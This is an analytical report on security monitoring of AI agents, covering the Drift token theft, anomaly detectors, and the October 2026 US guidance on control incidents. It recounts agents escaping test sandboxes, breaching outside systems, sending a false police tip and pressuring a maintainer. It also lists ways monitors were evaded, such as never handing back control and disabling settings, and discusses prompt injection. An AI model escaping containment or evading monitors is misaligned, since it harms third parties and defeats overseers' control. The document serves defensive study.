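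Lists of the attackers' IP addresses came too late to stop the theft. Google published its list on 26 August, eight days after the last activity it reported. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025), an advisory coordinated with CISA's parent department, followed on 12 September with the same 20 addresses. The lists still helped identify who had been targeted. Okta used Google's list to confirm that the failed attempts against it were part of the campaign.

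Eighteen of the 20 addresses were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Lists of Tor exit points are public, so a rule against Tor connections could have flagged the attackers in time wherever they used Tor. The rule would have missed them in Cloudflare's Salesforce account, where they used the other two addresses, rented from Amazon and the hosting company DigitalOcean.

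Cloudflare did have one clue of its own. On 9 August, three days before the first login, someone at the same Amazon address tested a token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer, and the test failed. One failed check from a large cloud provider means very little by itself, but an analyst with both sets of logs in one SIEM could have connected it with Drift's login on 12 August.

### Automatic withdrawal of access

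The bulk export took less than four minutes, so a human analyst relying on an hourly log could not have interrupted it, but an automatic rule could have. Salesforce sells policies that block an action or send an alert when a live event breaks a rule, and a customer might have used one to stop Drift from exporting more than a few hundred records. Automation suits this case because a mistaken block would only disconnect the chat agent until someone restored its access. A rule that withdrew Drift's access after the first odd query on 13 August would have prevented the export four days later.

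Okta's address restriction acted even earlier, refusing the token before it could be used to reach any data. Few companies set such restrictions because, as CyberScoop explains, the work is manual and needs input from every vendor. The FBI recommends them, and Okta also argues for proof of possession, which ties a token to the program that requested it. Both defenses depend on the attackers using the token outside Drift's systems, but these attackers had been inside Drift's cloud account. If they could run programs there, they might have sent requests from Drift's approved addresses. If the secret keys used for proof of possession had been stored beside the tokens, they might have copied those too. Okta, which sells products that support proof of possession, doesn't discuss these possibilities.

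Revoking the tokens on 20 August ended the attackers' access but did not prevent later harm from the stolen data. Secrets that attackers found in that data stay valid until each customer changes them, an AppOmni executive said in IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026). Cloudflare found 104 of its customers' access tokens in the stolen support cases and replaced them all, though it found no sign of misuse. The food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach and extortion demands in January 2026, and press reports traced the attack to data from the Drift thefts.

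### Whether this was an AI failure

Investigators reported no sign that anyone deceived Drift's model. The attackers stole Drift's tokens and sent their own requests straight to Salesforce, bypassing the model. The records that the 2026 joint guidance recommends for agents, such as prompts and reasoning, would therefore have contained no trace of the theft. They could have helped only if someone had compared them with Salesforce's log, where a request with no matching action in Drift's records would have been suspicious. Few customers could have made that comparison, because Salesloft ran the agent and Salesforce kept the other log.

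Later thefts support the view that the attackers could have used any integration with the same access. Teiss' *Salesforce revokes Gainsight app tokens after detecting unauthorized access attempts* reports that Salesforce revoked the tokens of Gainsight's applications in November 2025 after it noticed unusual activity. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 attackers entered the market intelligence service Klue through a credential that Klue had created for an abandoned prototype. They added code that collected customers' tokens, then used the tokens to take Salesforce data. Neither case relied on a chat agent. The FBI calls Drift an AI chatbot, but none of the measures in its advisory is specific to AI.

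Kovalsky still treats the Drift breach as a warning about AI agents. He argues that an agent's permissions tend to grow past what anyone approved, which he calls "authority drift". An agent picks up the access of systems it connects to, developers link it to new tools to solve immediate problems, broad permissions are quicker to set up than narrow ones, and nobody reviews the combined access. He is wrong that nobody had to breach Drift itself, because the attackers got the tokens from Drift's own cloud account.

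The breach is also weak evidence that access grows over time. None of the published accounts compares Drift's access at installation with its access in August 2025, so it may have been too broad from the start. The accounts do support Kovalsky's complaint that nobody revisits old access, but Klue's forgotten prototype shows that this happens without AI. An agent inventory would have listed Drift as approved at most of these companies and helped mainly at Zscaler, where the token remained valid after the company stopped using Drift.

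AI agents are still likely to make broad access more common. The developer of an agent that answers open-ended questions can't list in advance which records it will need, so the easy choice is to let it read nearly everything. A web form that adds a visitor's name to a mailing list, by contrast, needs permission to write to only one table. Cloudflare can't draw much of an excuse from this difficulty, however, because it used Drift to let website visitors contact the company, which hardly required permission to export the text of every support case.

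## Whether an AI agent's normal behaviour can be learned

A customer could have written Drift's baseline by hand, as a short list of network addresses. For most AI agents, whose work is more varied, the Department of War and the NSA expect UEBA software to learn a baseline from past logs. This works only if an agent's past behaviour predicts its future behaviour well, and if the software raises few enough false alarms for people to check.

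### How UEBA scores behaviour

UEBA software keeps a separate record for each person or program. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes two kinds of alert. A novelty alert goes off when an entity does something that is absent from its record, such as contacting a new outside address. A volume alert goes off when a count is far from its usual level, as measured by a z-score:

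z = (today's count − average count) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the count usually varies from day to day. Suppose the invoice agent reads an average of 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and one day it reads 90. The z-score for that day is (90 − 40) ÷ 10 = 5, well above a common alert threshold of 3.

If the daily counts followed a bell curve, a score of 5 or more would occur by chance about once in 3.5 million days. Counts of office work rarely do, since invoices pile up at the end of the month. Without that assumption, the average and standard deviation imply only that such days make up less than 4% of the total, which could be as many as 14 a year.

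The score also doesn't explain the extra files. The agent may have followed a hidden instruction to collect 50 customer records, or a clerk may have passed it an auditor's request for 50 old invoices. The count is 90 and the score is 5 in both cases, so no threshold can separate them. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives a similar example with response times. An agent that has become slower than its documentation specifies may be running a model that has drifted, may be short of computing power, or may have been maliciously modified.

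A second method scores the order of actions. The software counts how often each action has followed another, turns the counts into probabilities, and adds up how surprising each step is:

surprise = −log₂ P(second action, given the first) − log₂ P(third action, given the second) − …

Suppose that after opening an invoice, the agent writes a summary 90% of the time, and after writing a summary, it messages the clerk 90% of the time. Those two steps together score 0.3. Suppose also that it opens the customer list after an invoice only 1% of the time, and then mails an outsider 2% of the time. Those two steps together score 12.3, so an alert set at 10 would catch the theft.

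It would also flag a clerk's request that the agent check an invoice from a printing firm and then send the firm the customer list for a mailing. If the agent did that every week, the sequence would become probable and the theft would score low. A step that has never occurred before has an estimated probability of zero, which makes its surprise infinite, so designers assign it a small probability instead. The value they choose largely determines how the software reacts to any new task.

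### How many alarms are real

Suppose an organisation's agents make one million tool calls a day, ten of them malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises 9.9 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about 1% of its alarms are real. At five minutes each, checking all the alarms would take 84 hours, a full day's work for ten or eleven analysts. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

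Grouping calls into sessions can help a great deal, depending on how the detector scores a session. At 200 calls per session, there would be 5,000 sessions a day.

| What the detector scores | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each call separately | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Each call, with one alarm per session that has any flagged call | 9.9 | 905 | 1.1% |
| Each session as a whole, ten sessions attacked | 9.9 | 5 | 66% |
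| Each session as a whole, all ten malicious calls in one session | 1 | 5 | 17% |

The second row shows that merging alarms is not enough. A harmless session has 200 chances to set off a false alarm, so 18% of harmless sessions set off at least one (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰), assuming the errors are independent. The large gain comes only if the detector judges the whole session once and still has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. In the experiments below, no detector did this at a useful detection rate on realistic traffic.

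### How regular agents are

Baselines are most likely to work for agents with a narrow range of tasks. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) presents a system that learns which tool calls normally follow the last few, and the usual values in each call, and blocks everything else. A customer service agent used in testing had 15 tools, but at any given point in its work, an average of only 1.8 had ever been called next.

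Dang trained the system on 400 harmless runs and tested it on another 100, of which it caused two to fail. Because this test was small, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. Across three agents with narrow jobs, attacks succeeded 79.0% of the time without protection and 2.2% with it. For two agents with more open-ended jobs, planning travel and doing research, attacks succeeded 8.6% and 12.6% of the time. The harmless runs and the attacks came from different benchmarks, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

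Some indirect evidence suggests that agents are more regular than people. In *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), 12 people, a set of scripted bots and a set of AI agents did the same three tasks on websites. The people produced the most varied combinations of clicks, scrolls and other events, the bots were generally more repetitive, and the agents often fell between them. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found that each of six web agents could be identified by its habits in controlled scenarios. This evidence is indirect because both experiments measured how a visitor uses a web page, and an agent could scroll the same way every day while opening quite different records.

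A baseline may not transfer from one agent to another. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) sorted the actions of three agent systems into categories and found that carrying out commands made up 29.5% of the actions in one system's sample and 17.3% in another's. Differences in the tasks may explain some of that gap. Still, the NSA's advice to compare each program with its peers in the same role seems safest to apply when the peers run the same software.

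### Detectors tested on agents' logs

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learned the normal order of tool calls for two agents with fixed workflows, one directing patients to clinic departments and one submitting purchase requests. A language model then checked whether each run made sense, for instance whether the agent sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. The dataset has 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each agent.

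With DeepSeek-V3 as the checking model, the system caught 96.3% of the abnormal clinic runs, and the published scores imply a false alarm rate of about 3%. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B-IT, it caught 93.3% but had a false alarm rate of about 36%. Liu and colleagues tried the system on a technology company's own agent, where it caught 132 of 140 runs that testers had disrupted. They call this 94.3% accuracy, but it is a detection rate and does not count alarms on normal runs.

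In *Skynet*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) also trained a detector only on normal behaviour, using 4,494 runs in simulated homes, science exercises and online shops. The detector turns each run into a graph of steps and measures the graph's distance from the nearest of 150 typical patterns. It flagged 5 of 562 normal test runs (0.89%) and caught 89.4% of 808 attacks and failures from three other datasets. It caught 74% of prompt injections delivered through material the agent reads, the type of attack used on the invoice agent. In a separate experiment, replacing the 150 patterns with a single one cut detection from 94.8% to 65.6%, which suggests that one average describes normal behaviour poorly.

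The 0.89% figure is probably too optimistic. The normal runs and most of the abnormal ones came from different kinds of task, so a detector could score well by recognising an unfamiliar source. One of the three datasets, ATBench, includes about 500 safe runs that would have made a fairer test.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) used ATBench's safe runs, but its detectors were trained on attacks as well as normal sessions. The best detector by overall ranking caught 61.3% of the attacks and flagged 21.1% of the safe sessions. On a second dataset, with 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions, another detector caught 92.7% of the attacks with a 7.1% false-alarm rate. All of those attacks were on a single model, while the normal sessions came from eight, so the detector may have partly learned that model's style.

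Zavrak also tested which records a detector needs. The measure is AUROC, the chance that an attacked session gets a higher score than a normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors that used only the tool's name, the response length and a hash of the inputs reached 0.64. Those that used the text of the inputs and responses reached 0.89 or more. A baseline built on login times and connection counts would therefore miss most of the evidence. The detectors without access to the text had reached 0.90 when the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, because they could memorise which tools went with which task.

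Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) report the most discouraging results, in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. In 11 earlier evaluations they examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test data. They trained their own detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic runs, some with hijacked agents. One based on the order of tool calls caught 68.2% of attacks with 4.5% false alarms. A simpler one, based on which tools an agent used and general features of the run, caught 77.1% but flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of harmless sessions designed to be hard to classify. The auditor's request for 50 invoices would probably count as one of these hard harmless sessions.

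Abbasi and colleagues then tried the trained detectors on a second benchmark, AgentDojo, where all of them did about as well as guessing, including one that was nearly perfect on AgentDrift. That detector had probably learned how the data were made, since the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the normal training runs and 5% of the attacked ones.

A released monitor called AlignmentCheck did better on AgentDojo. It asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request, and it has no baseline. Knowing whether an action serves the request would distinguish the auditor's job from the theft. With Llama 3.3 70B, AlignmentCheck caught 90.0% of hijacked sessions and flagged 17.3% of harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caught 88.3% and flagged 3.8%, but that version flagged 31.3% of harmless sessions on AgentDrift.

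The last column of the table below uses Abbasi and colleagues' formula to put the results on one scale, assuming that 2% of sessions contain an attack:

share of alarms that are real = (0.02 × detection rate) ÷ (0.02 × detection rate + 0.98 × false alarm rate)

| Detector and test data | Detected | False alarms | Real alarms at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, clinic agent, DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% | 3.3% | 37% |
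| Zhang and colleagues, three datasets combined | 89.4% | 0.89% | 67% |
| Zavrak, larger dataset | 92.7% | 7.1% | 21% |
| Zavrak, ATBench | 61.3% | 21.1% | 6% |
| Abbasi and colleagues, order of tool calls, AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% | 24% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 10% |

A 2% attack rate is high. At 0.2%, or ten attacked sessions in 5,000, even Zhang and colleagues' detector would be right in only about one in six of its alerts.

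### What an update does to the baseline

An organisation can change an agent's model, standing instructions or tools in an afternoon, and each change can make the old baseline wrong. If a new model version opens every file twice, once to plan and once to work, the invoice agent will average 80 openings a day, which gives a z-score of 4 every day until someone resets the baseline. If the new version instead opens only ten files a day, an attack that adds 50 openings brings the count to 60, which is a z-score of 2 against the old baseline and sets off no alarm.

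Dang replaced 20% of an agent's tools to measure the effect of new ones, and the share of harmless tasks that failed rose from 2.0% to 24.0%. The share fell to 3.8% after people approved 350 of the new sequences of actions. The approvals took an estimated 8.75 hours of analysts' time, or 90 seconds per sequence, which is a short time to judge whether an unfamiliar sequence is safe.

Better training can reduce the problem. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from the detector that reads the order of tools, its false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. For a version trained with some names hidden, the rate stayed between about 5% and 7%, although that version became worse at ranking attacks above normal sessions.

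Changes to a hosted model are harder to handle because the customer may not know about them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers can update a model's weights, safety rules and servers without changing the address or version that customers use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

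The insurer could help reveal such changes by repeating a fixed set of requests, such as its old claims. *RADE* (2026) proposes counting how often two versions produce different outcomes for the same request, such as answering, refusing or passing it to a person. If 30 of 1,000 requests come out differently, the drift is 3%. But an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes, found that the same version disagreed with itself 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. A customer should therefore first run the old version twice to measure how much disagreement is normal.

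*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict rule for a known model change: suspend the agent, discard its baseline, build a new one in testing, and reinstate the agent only if it passes. This avoids comparing the new model with the old model's behaviour, but it takes the agent out of service. Building the baseline quickly makes it less accurate. An estimate of the standard deviation from five days of counts is typically off by about a third, compared with about an eighth from 30 days. If an agent's model changes every month, though, a 30-day baseline would be out of date as soon as it was ready.

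### Fixed limits

A fixed limit defines what an agent may do, regardless of its past behaviour. If the invoice agent may open only invoices, it can fetch the auditor's 50 invoices but not the 50 customer records, so the limit distinguishes two cases that had the same z-score. The limit also still applies after a model update. At a December 2026 event covered by MeriTalk, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio advised agencies to authorise an agent's connections to specific data sources and block all others at the network level, and warned them not to rely on the agent's instructions as a guardrail.

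In *Authenticated Workflows*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) argue that attackers routinely get past probabilistic filters, and that a system should instead reject any operation without valid cryptographic proof that it is authentic and allowed. Rajagopalan works for a security company, MACAW Security, but the argument doesn't depend on its products. Dang's results partly support it. For the customer service agent, 42% of the blocked attempts to steal data in several steps failed only because the agent had never used the final tool, so a plain list of permitted tools would also have stopped them.

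The other 58% used a familiar tool at the wrong point, so a list of tools would not have stopped them. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a series of individually permitted actions can break a rule even when no attacker is involved. For example, an agent might have permission to add suppliers and to approve payments, while company policy forbids anyone to do both for the same supplier. A fixed rule can cover that case if somebody thinks of it beforehand, but a learned baseline might flag it without one, unless the agent was already doing it when the software learned what was normal.

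Fixed limits are therefore the better first defence against actions that nobody wants the agent to take, and baselines are more useful for choosing which of the remaining sessions a person should read. Monitoring depends more on the baseline as the agent's job gets broader, but Dang's learned sequences gave the least protection for broad jobs.

### Automatic shutdown

An agent can finish an attack before an analyst opens the alert. According to MeriTalk, Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate said at the same event that his company is developing an automated kill switch, which would detect departures from an agent's normal behaviour and quarantine the agent. He added that organisations could keep a person in charge for critical systems, so that false alarms don't cause shutdowns.

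The experiments offer limited support for such a switch. Zavrak and Abbasi and colleagues scored sessions only after they had ended, so their detection rates don't measure how many attacks would have been prevented. A switch has to decide during the session, with less evidence. Speed is less of an obstacle, since Dang's system added about 2 milliseconds to each call.

Whether stopping the agent is worthwhile depends on costs as well as on the share of real alarms. Shutdown pays when

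real alarms × loss prevented > false alarms × cost of a needless stop

In the call-by-call example, with 9.9 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, automatic stops break even if an attack costs about 101 times as much as a needless stop. If a needless stop wastes $40 of a clerk's time, the break-even loss is about $4,000. The theft of a customer list could easily cost more, so a 1% share of real alarms doesn't by itself rule out automatic action.

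But a switch that stopped a session at its first flagged call would interrupt 18% of harmless sessions. Staff would probably disable the switch or stop using the agent. For an agent that orders medicine or keeps a network running, a needless stop could also cost far more than $40.

Sending every doubtful action to a person shifts the burden to the reviewer. *Token-Flow Firewall* (2026) tested several defences on 38 harmless tasks, and three of them referred every task to human review. The paper's own system referred none and allowed 97.4% of the tasks, though the test was small and run by the system's developers. NIST's staff warned that people who have to approve every permission request soon stop reading them.

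False alarms do less harm under the narrow containment that the NSA recommends. If the software only holds one message for ten minutes, a false alarm causes only a short delay, so the break-even loss is lower. Stopping an agent completely can also cause damage. An agent that is moving records between two databases may have deleted them from the first but not yet written them to the second, so a kill switch needs a way to finish or undo the step in progress.

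## The October 2026 guidance on agents in training and testing

The newest US guidance on agents, which covers the laboratories where companies train and test them, also includes automatic shutdown. On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but it may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA particularly has in mind unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards". Testers sometimes switch safeguards off to find out the most a model can do, so an agent in a test can be more dangerous than the released product.

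The practices deal with what the agencies call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed actions" that breach the explicit or implicit limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system is the target, while in a control incident an AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment could cause a control incident without breaching any computer.

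### The laboratory incidents

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or testing between July and October 2026, according to a count in TechRadar by Ariel Parnes, co-founder of Mitiga, which sells security services. His own tally is over 80. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the companies' own researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of escapes over the summer. Nobody can determine the total, because escapes that no monitor recorded leave little evidence.

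The most serious disclosed case began in an isolated OpenAI test. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a proxy that fetched software packages for them, and eventually reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The intrusion also involved four accounts on four outside services.

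Anthropic's agents could reach the internet without breaking out of their test environment. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the test machines connected, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Anthropic later reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which models had reached real systems. In one, a model solved a hacking exercise by publishing a malicious package to a public software registry, and real machines downloaded and ran it. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

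Anthropic had little chance of catching these runs through its routine monitoring. It checked only a 0.2% sample of the traffic that included them, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). If the sample consisted of whole runs chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one of the three was 1 − 0.998³, or about 0.6%. That chance would reach 50% only if there were nearly 350 such runs. Sampling at this rate can measure how often a common fault occurs, but it will almost always miss a fault that appears in only a few runs.

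OpenAI also disclosed a case from a test run by an outside company, Irregular. The exercise's fictional target happened to have the same name as a real internet domain. The test environment was supposed to be isolated but could reach the internet, and the model broke into the real site. Irregular later said that its customers' public disclosures all traced back to one issue in one test scenario. A count of 30 incidents may therefore represent far fewer separate failures.

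The Irregular case fits the agencies' definition poorly. The operator told the model to attack a target of that name, so the attack was arguably instructed, and the mistake was in the test. The agencies might reply that the model was still under an implicit limit to attack nothing outside the exercise, and one of their examples of a control incident is an agent exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error. But that limit would not restrain a model that treats everything it can reach as part of the exercise. Either way, the site's owner suffered an ordinary break-in.

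The British government's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour when it deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards. Agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The tests show that these actions can happen without a flaw in the sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain a test, although the 8% is not a failure rate for products on sale.

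### The four layers of Practice 3.2

In the third practice, monitoring, an operator defines what each agent may do and where its boundary lies, then monitors four layers: the model, the harness, the host and the network. The harness is the software that runs the model and its tools. It sends text to the model, reads the tool call in the reply, carries it out and returns the result. The host is the computer the harness runs on. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists agents' reasoning, outputs and trajectories (the full sequences of their steps) among the things to monitor.

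The table below applies the layers to an escape like the one that ended at Hugging Face. The entries are inferences from what each layer can record, not findings from OpenAI's investigation.

| Layer | What it might record | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A written plan to attack the package proxy | A plan the model never writes down |
| Harness | The commands the agent sent to probe the proxy | What a program does after the agent starts it |
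| Host | A new program or a changed setting | Activity on other machines |
| Network | A connection from the proxy to an unfamiliar site | The contents, if they are encrypted |

Suppose an agent writes and runs a script that sends 5,000 requests to an outside site. The harness may log a single tool call, while the network log has 5,000 entries. But an analyst can't tell from the network log whether the agent wrote the script to finish its task or to get out of the sandbox. The analyst would need the agent's reasoning or earlier tool calls, and even those might not be enough.

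An organisation that follows the Department of War's capabilities should already have much of the host and network evidence. But the department doesn't explicitly require recording prompts and tool calls, which the model and harness layers would capture. On this point, the voluntary guidance for laboratories is more specific than the department's binding text.

The agencies also recommend canaries, which are decoys that an agent has no legitimate reason to touch. An operator might leave a fake password in a folder outside the agent's permitted area and raise an alert if anyone uses it. Unlike a behaviour baseline, a canary needs no record of normal activity, and it should raise few false alarms because ordinary work never involves it. But a canary catches only agents that find it, so decoys on the host would miss an agent that went straight from the package proxy to the internet.

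The first practice includes more familiar defences, such as a strict list of permitted network destinations, a monitored gateway for all outside traffic, and infrastructure that the operator discards after one use. The agencies name "zero-trust controls" among the preparations for an incident and tell operators to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Rose and colleagues asked organisations in 2020 to treat their network as already compromised, and the agencies now advise much the same suspicion of a program that the organisation itself is running.

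### Using AI to monitor the agents

Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying solely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain test models. But Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI for this work because they have too much data for people to read.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's system, which starts with probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. A second model reviews the agent's reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can read the whole transcript before deciding whether to alert a person. For sensitive work, OpenAI also compares the case with network logs, according to Diario TI. This comparison is valuable because the logs don't depend on a model's judgement.

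METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, tested an earlier version of this system between 21 July and 11 August. They found that about 10% of the internal coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. An agent could also postpone review indefinitely by never handing control back to the user, and two settings in its requests turned monitoring off. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults. A METR test in March found comparable problems with Anthropic's monitors. Changing one setting made review much less likely, and very basic attempts to manipulate the monitoring models succeeded.

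These findings explain the agencies' fourth practice, which concerns the monitors themselves. Operators should attack their own monitors before relying on them, and keep agents from accessing or interfering with monitoring processes and logs. They should also assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor reading it, much like a hidden instruction in a stored prompt.

The agencies recommend a policy for shutting down when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. This would remove much of the benefit of disabling a monitor, but only if the operator notices the failure. An agent that never hands back control might look like one with a long task, and no alarm would sound unless the operator had set a maximum time between reviews.

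### How long detection and notification took

OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI expanded the monitors after the incident and already knew what they needed to detect. A live case from September is more persuasive. A model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, and reached the open internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

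Parnes lists three much longer delays.

| Incident | Delay | What the delay measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model reaches the internet in September | Up to 15 minutes | Escape to automatic alert |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July | 72 days | Action to detection |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian system | 84 days | Breach to notification |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies in May | About four months | Breach to confirmation |

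Parnes attributes the 72 days to Anthropic and states the other two figures on his own authority. Counting 72 days from 18 July puts the discovery of the police tip on 28 September. The 84 days are harder to interpret because they don't show when OpenAI discovered the Australian breach. Discovery on day 80 would mean bad monitoring but prompt notification, while discovery on day 5 would mean good monitoring but very slow notification. Google's four months could likewise include a long investigation after an early suspicion.

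These delays matter because victims' logs may expire before the notice arrives. Parnes warns of this for a typical retention period of 90 days, though on his own figures it would have happened only in the Google case. Australia would have had only six days left to find the right system and copy its records. A US civilian agency that met OMB's one-year minimum would still have had its logs in all three cases. A company relying on Salesforce's free daily files would have lost them long before the notice arrived.

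Under the eighth practice, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including organisations it only passed through to reach its final target. They should also share timelines and transcripts with the victims' investigators. All of this is voluntary. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. If the 72 hours started at discovery, as reporting deadlines often do, the rule could have shortened the Australian delay but not the 72 days in which Anthropic didn't know about the police tip.

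Someone also has to be available to receive fast alerts. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's alerts reach human responders only during working hours, except in its most advanced training runs, and that alerts for internal coding traffic are switched off. An alert sent at 6 p.m. on a Friday might not reach anyone until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. That is about twice the 30-hour head start in the Hugging Face replay, so automatic containment matters most where nobody is on call.

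### Identity and prompt injection

Parnes has two main objections to the guidance. The first is that the layers in Practice 3.2 leave out identity, meaning service accounts, access tokens and the permissions that let one program use another. A deployed agent acts through these. His company stands to gain if customers pay more attention to identity records, but readers can judge the objection against the text of the guidance.

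He is right that none of the four layers is identity, so operators have no separate monitoring layer for how agents use credentials. The agencies do list credential management among the basic preparations, tell operators to limit each agent's access to what its task needs, and recommend revoking the credentials an agent has accessed if the operator controls them. As Parnes points out, a victim has to revoke the tokens in its own systems itself. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that the agencies refer readers to IR 8587, NIST's report on protecting identity tokens.

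The omission does less harm in a sealed test, where an agent should hold few real credentials and the harness can log every call, than it does once an agent escapes. The Hugging Face intrusion involved accounts on four outside services, and login and token records would be the natural place to trace that activity. The omission matters most for deployed agents. In the Salesloft Drift breach, for example, attackers used an agent's tokens without going through the agent. Participants in NIST's May workshop shared Parnes's concern, according to ExecutiveGov, and asked for better governance of non-human identities, particularly service accounts and credentials.

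His second objection is that the definition of a control incident excludes prompt injection. A footnote confirms this, since NIST, NSA and CISA treat actions that result from an adversarial prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model as instructed. The invoice agent that mails a customer list because of a line of white text has therefore not caused a control incident, although its operator never wanted the message sent.

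The two are worth separating because they call for different investigations. If an attacker planted the instruction, investigators need to find the attacker, block the source and check who else received the same text. If there was no such instruction, they need to find out why the model chose that action and whether similar agents are doing the same. The agencies also warn developers recovering from an uninstructed action not to reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect next time. Retraining could make it harder to detect if the model learned to hide the action instead of avoiding it.

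NIST also planned this division. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering a revised incident guide with one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, plus a separate document for highly capable agents in training and testing. The October practices are that separate document. Prompt injection would presumably belong in the first part of the guide. Until NIST finishes the guide, a company that deploys agents has the April joint guidance, which covers manipulated agents, but no equivalent incident plan from NIST.

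An operator can't apply the definition when the alarm goes off. A message to an unknown address looks the same whether the agent obeyed hidden text or acted on its own, and the operator can tell which happened only by reading what the agent had read. The distinction is useful for deciding how to investigate and where to report, but it is a poor basis for deciding what to log or when to stop an agent. Most of the agencies' technical controls don't depend on it. For example, a strict list of permitted destinations would block the invoice agent's message in either case.

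The distinction is harder to draw when agents message each other. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's agents had told one another about flaws weeks before the Hugging Face attack. If one agent leaves a note that leads a second to break out, the second has followed an instruction that came from neither its operator nor a human attacker. The definition covers actions by "one or more" agents, so the sensible reading is that the pair caused a single control incident.

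### Evidence the agent can't write

An agent's account can be false even when the agent is not concealing anything. The Anthropic models' instructions described an offline simulation. If such a model published a package to a real registry, it might describe the registry as simulated in both its reasoning and its report. The registry's log would record a real upload, with a time and an account. An analyst who relied on the agent's transcript could read all of it and conclude that nothing had left the laboratory.

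The receiving system's log avoids this problem because it records what arrived, whatever the sender believed or intended. The agent also can't normally edit it. Parnes notes that agents have weakened their own monitors, and an agent that controls its host may also be able to change the harness's log. To alter the registry's log, it would have to break into the registry and gain enough access to change its records.

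Some agents will manage that, so the receiving system should send copies of its log to storage that its own administrators can't easily alter. The agencies similarly ask laboratories for tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that are good enough to reconstruct an agent's tool calls and reasoning. They also want people to verify the key facts, with cross-checks by models from a different family than the one under investigation. Using a different family is sensible because two copies of the same model may well make the same mistake.

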